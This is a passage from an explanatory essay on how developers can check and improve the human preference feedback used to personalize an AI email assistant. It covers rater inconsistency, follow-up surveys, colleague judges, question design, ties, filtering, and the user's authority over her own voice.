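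In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores when only minor wording changed. In 31 of 392 comparisons where one request should clearly count as more harmful than the other, people got the order wrong by more than 15 points. A developer could give the manager a similar test by including a draft with the wrong delivery date. If she prefers it to the correct one, she probably isn't reading carefully.

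Randomly shuffling the order of two drafts is common. It turns any habit of favoring one side from a systematic error into a random one, but it doesn't show whether a particular person has that habit. To measure it, the developer could repeat half of the comparisons in the original layout and half with the drafts swapped. If the manager picks the same draft as before 80% of the time in the original layout and 60% of the time in the swapped one, the layout is probably affecting her choices.

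These checks take time that could go to new comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking everything would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset, but they don't say how many repeats are enough. Repetition also can't reveal differences in how people understand a word like "helpful". To find those, the developer has to ask the manager what she thinks the question means.

### Asking again after the advice has been used

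A person can consistently choose advice that does them no good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, but their well-being had not improved more than the control group's.

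Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who received personalized advice also reported higher well-being than those who received advice without personalization. A developer who compared only those two groups would have found the results encouraging, and one who counted only how many people followed the advice would have found them even more encouraging. But the comparison with people who chatted about hobbies showed that advice brought no lasting benefit beyond that of an ordinary conversation.

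A larger experiment also found that people's opinion of their conversations differed from how they felt afterward. According to Fortune (2026), researchers followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days and assigned half of them to have personal conversations with chatbots. The chatbot users thought well of the conversations, but they may have left the users lonelier.

A follow-up could ask the manager whether she is glad she sent a particular email. The developer should also ask this about emails she wrote alone, since she may be glad about most emails that got a friendly answer. Following up takes weeks, and some users will ignore the question. About 95% of Luettgau's participants returned, but an app that doesn't pay people for their answers would probably get a lower response rate.

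### Asking people who know her

Colleagues may judge traits such as wit better than the manager does. They should take the same test she does, picking her real reply from a set that also contains the assistant's draft and some decoys. The developer can then compare their accuracy with hers.

A second judge is most useful when their mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose a colleague accepts 60% of matching drafts and 30% of decoys, so each acceptance doubles the odds of a match. If the colleague and the first user from the decoy example both accept a draft, and their mistakes are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 × 2 = 3.2, and the chance of a match rises from 50% to 76%.

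Friends often failed to identify the real person in the impersonation game, so developers can't assume that other judges are accurate. The manager's suppliers know best how she writes to them, but she might not want them to read five versions of her refusal.

### Better questions and more practice

Developers can try to get better answers instead of filtering out bad ones. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could bring people's choices closer to the standard a training method assumes, without changing what people want.

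Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of short routes. Many training methods assume that people prefer the route that collects more points along the way. Another possible standard is how good the driver's decisions were. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination could win by points but lose on decisions. The researchers tried to move people toward each standard:

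| Method | People per group | Toward points | Toward good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing how each route scores on the standard | 39–43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Teaching the standard, with practice | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Significant shift | No clear shift |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | Not significant |

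Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder standard and then a second game tired people out. Changing the question was easy, but its effects were unpredictable. In a version of the game that involved chance, one new question significantly moved people toward a standard it was not meant to encourage.

Closer agreement with the assumed standard did not always help the trained system. The system learned worse goals from the choices of people who had learned to judge by points than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to a limit on what their method can infer from such choices.

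The results don't transfer directly to email. Participants knew how many points everything was worth, whereas the manager has no scoring rules for a good reply. In addition, the standards differ mainly when people judge a series of actions, but most feedback on language models concerns a single answer. Still, the results suggest that replacing an unlabeled rating button with "Would you have written this?" may help only a little, and that some practice with examples could help more.

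Whether people compare items or score them also affects their feedback. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more with one another when they chose between two items than when they scored each one. On the five-point scale, some experts gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and others 81%. Comparisons avoid this difference in how people use a scale.

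People can also say how sure they are of a preference, though the retest of personalized AI answers was too small to show whether strong preferences are more stable. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, annotators rated one answer as much better or slightly better than the other, or marked a tie. The extra detail did not change which models ranked higher, but it helped annotators feel confident in their ratings.

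A "no preference" option keeps people from inventing a preference. If the manager has no preference between warm and curt replies but has to choose in ten comparisons, her choices have about a one in three chance of splitting 7–3 or more unevenly, which could look like a real preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined ties on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for closely matched ones, so people seem to use the option mostly where it is appropriate.

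Some people may declare ties to avoid thinking. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group, and the paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But agreement with the group is a poor test of feedback for a personal assistant, which should learn where the manager differs from other people.

Studies differ in whether they ask people to assess details before or after making an overall choice. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) had raters choose between two synthetic voices and locked that choice before asking about specific qualities, so that they could not change it to fit their reasons. Annotators for *Command A* instead scored each answer and could mark its faults before choosing. But asking about details doesn't guarantee that people judge each one separately. Carlson discarded ratings of individual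 sections of astrological descriptions after noticing that people ranked nearly every section of their favorite description first.

An immediate overall choice seems better for the question "Would I say this?", because the manager writes most of her emails without much reflection. Asking her about details first may suit "Do I approve of this?", though guided interviews like those about the swapped photographs would take too long.

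### Combining different kinds of feedback

Choices, edits and past behavior have different weaknesses, so it helps to collect all three. For example, a user may leave a draft unedited partly because of their opinion of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people with favorable attitudes toward AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while those with negative attitudes made more unnecessary corrections but were more accurate overall. Emails the manager wrote without AI can help a developer work out why she left a draft unedited.

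Evidence on combining all three is thin, but people's choices seem to work well alongside explicit criteria. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had a language model read participants' choices and propose criteria that could explain them, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. A statistical model then weighted each criterion based on the choices. It predicted 72.8% of new participants' clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly. Because the weights came from other people's choices, this is stronger evidence for learned criteria than for personal ones.

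Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of judgments for different questions. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying a ticket may still be a bad decision. A system could learn more from both judgments than from either one. A developer could likewise record "I would write this" and "I want this" separately.

### What to do with inconsistent judgments

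A developer who finds inconsistent judgments can correct for the noise during training, give those judgments less weight, or drop them. This choice can affect the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The change does not show that the new verdicts were better, and the researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting improves reward models.

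Filtering can also waste information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 clear preferences out of 673 judgments that favored one answer. If the error rates implied by its retest are right, each of the 382 weaker judgments carried roughly a third as much information about a close call as a clear judgment did, and together they held about a third of the total. Giving them less weight instead of discarding them would have preserved some of that information. If the weaker judgments changed on retest only because the preferences were mild, they may not even need a lower weight.

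A stronger reason for caution is that some people are rightly undecided. The manager's ratings of replies to a loyal but unreliable supplier may vary because there are good reasons on both sides. If the developer drops those ratings, the assistant will learn only from easy cases and may answer the hard ones with confidence she doesn't have. The typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated, so a strict filter could exclude most people, including some whose scores conflicted for good reasons.

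When a person's feedback on a topic is repeatedly inconsistent, it seems better for the assistant to ask what they want. When a loyal supplier is late again, the assistant could offer the manager a warm draft and a firm one instead of choosing for her. If she is inconsistent about greetings, which matter little, the developer can safely give those ratings less weight.

### Who decides how she sounds

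All of these checks compare the manager's judgment with evidence such as her old emails or her colleagues' opinions. She could object that nobody knows better than she does how she should sound. If she approves a warm draft and the developer discards her approval because a colleague said "that's not like her", the colleague has gained some control over her voice. Relying on her old emails also takes some control from her, because it holds her to habits she may be trying to change.

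Despite her authority, she can be wrong about how she would write, but that isn't a reason for the assistant to imitate her old emails.

The developer can give her the results and let her decide. The assistant might tell her, "You approved this draft, but your last eleven replies to similar requests were much shorter. Which would you like me to follow?" She could choose the draft's style, the shorter one, or different styles for different suppliers.

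General warnings about AI did not change which paragraphs writers accepted, so information about a particular draft is more promising. In the delivery game, people's choices changed when the researchers displayed each route's score, even without instructions to use it. This suggests that people use specific information, but also that showing it can bias their choices. A manager who sees "much shorter" beside every draft may start choosing shorter ones to be consistent.

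The developer should record a user's first judgment before showing her any results, and store her later decision separately. The first judgment can help estimate how well she predicts her own writing, and the assistant can follow the later decision. The developer should ask her colleagues for their opinions only if she has agreed to it, and should show her those opinions before they affect the assistant.
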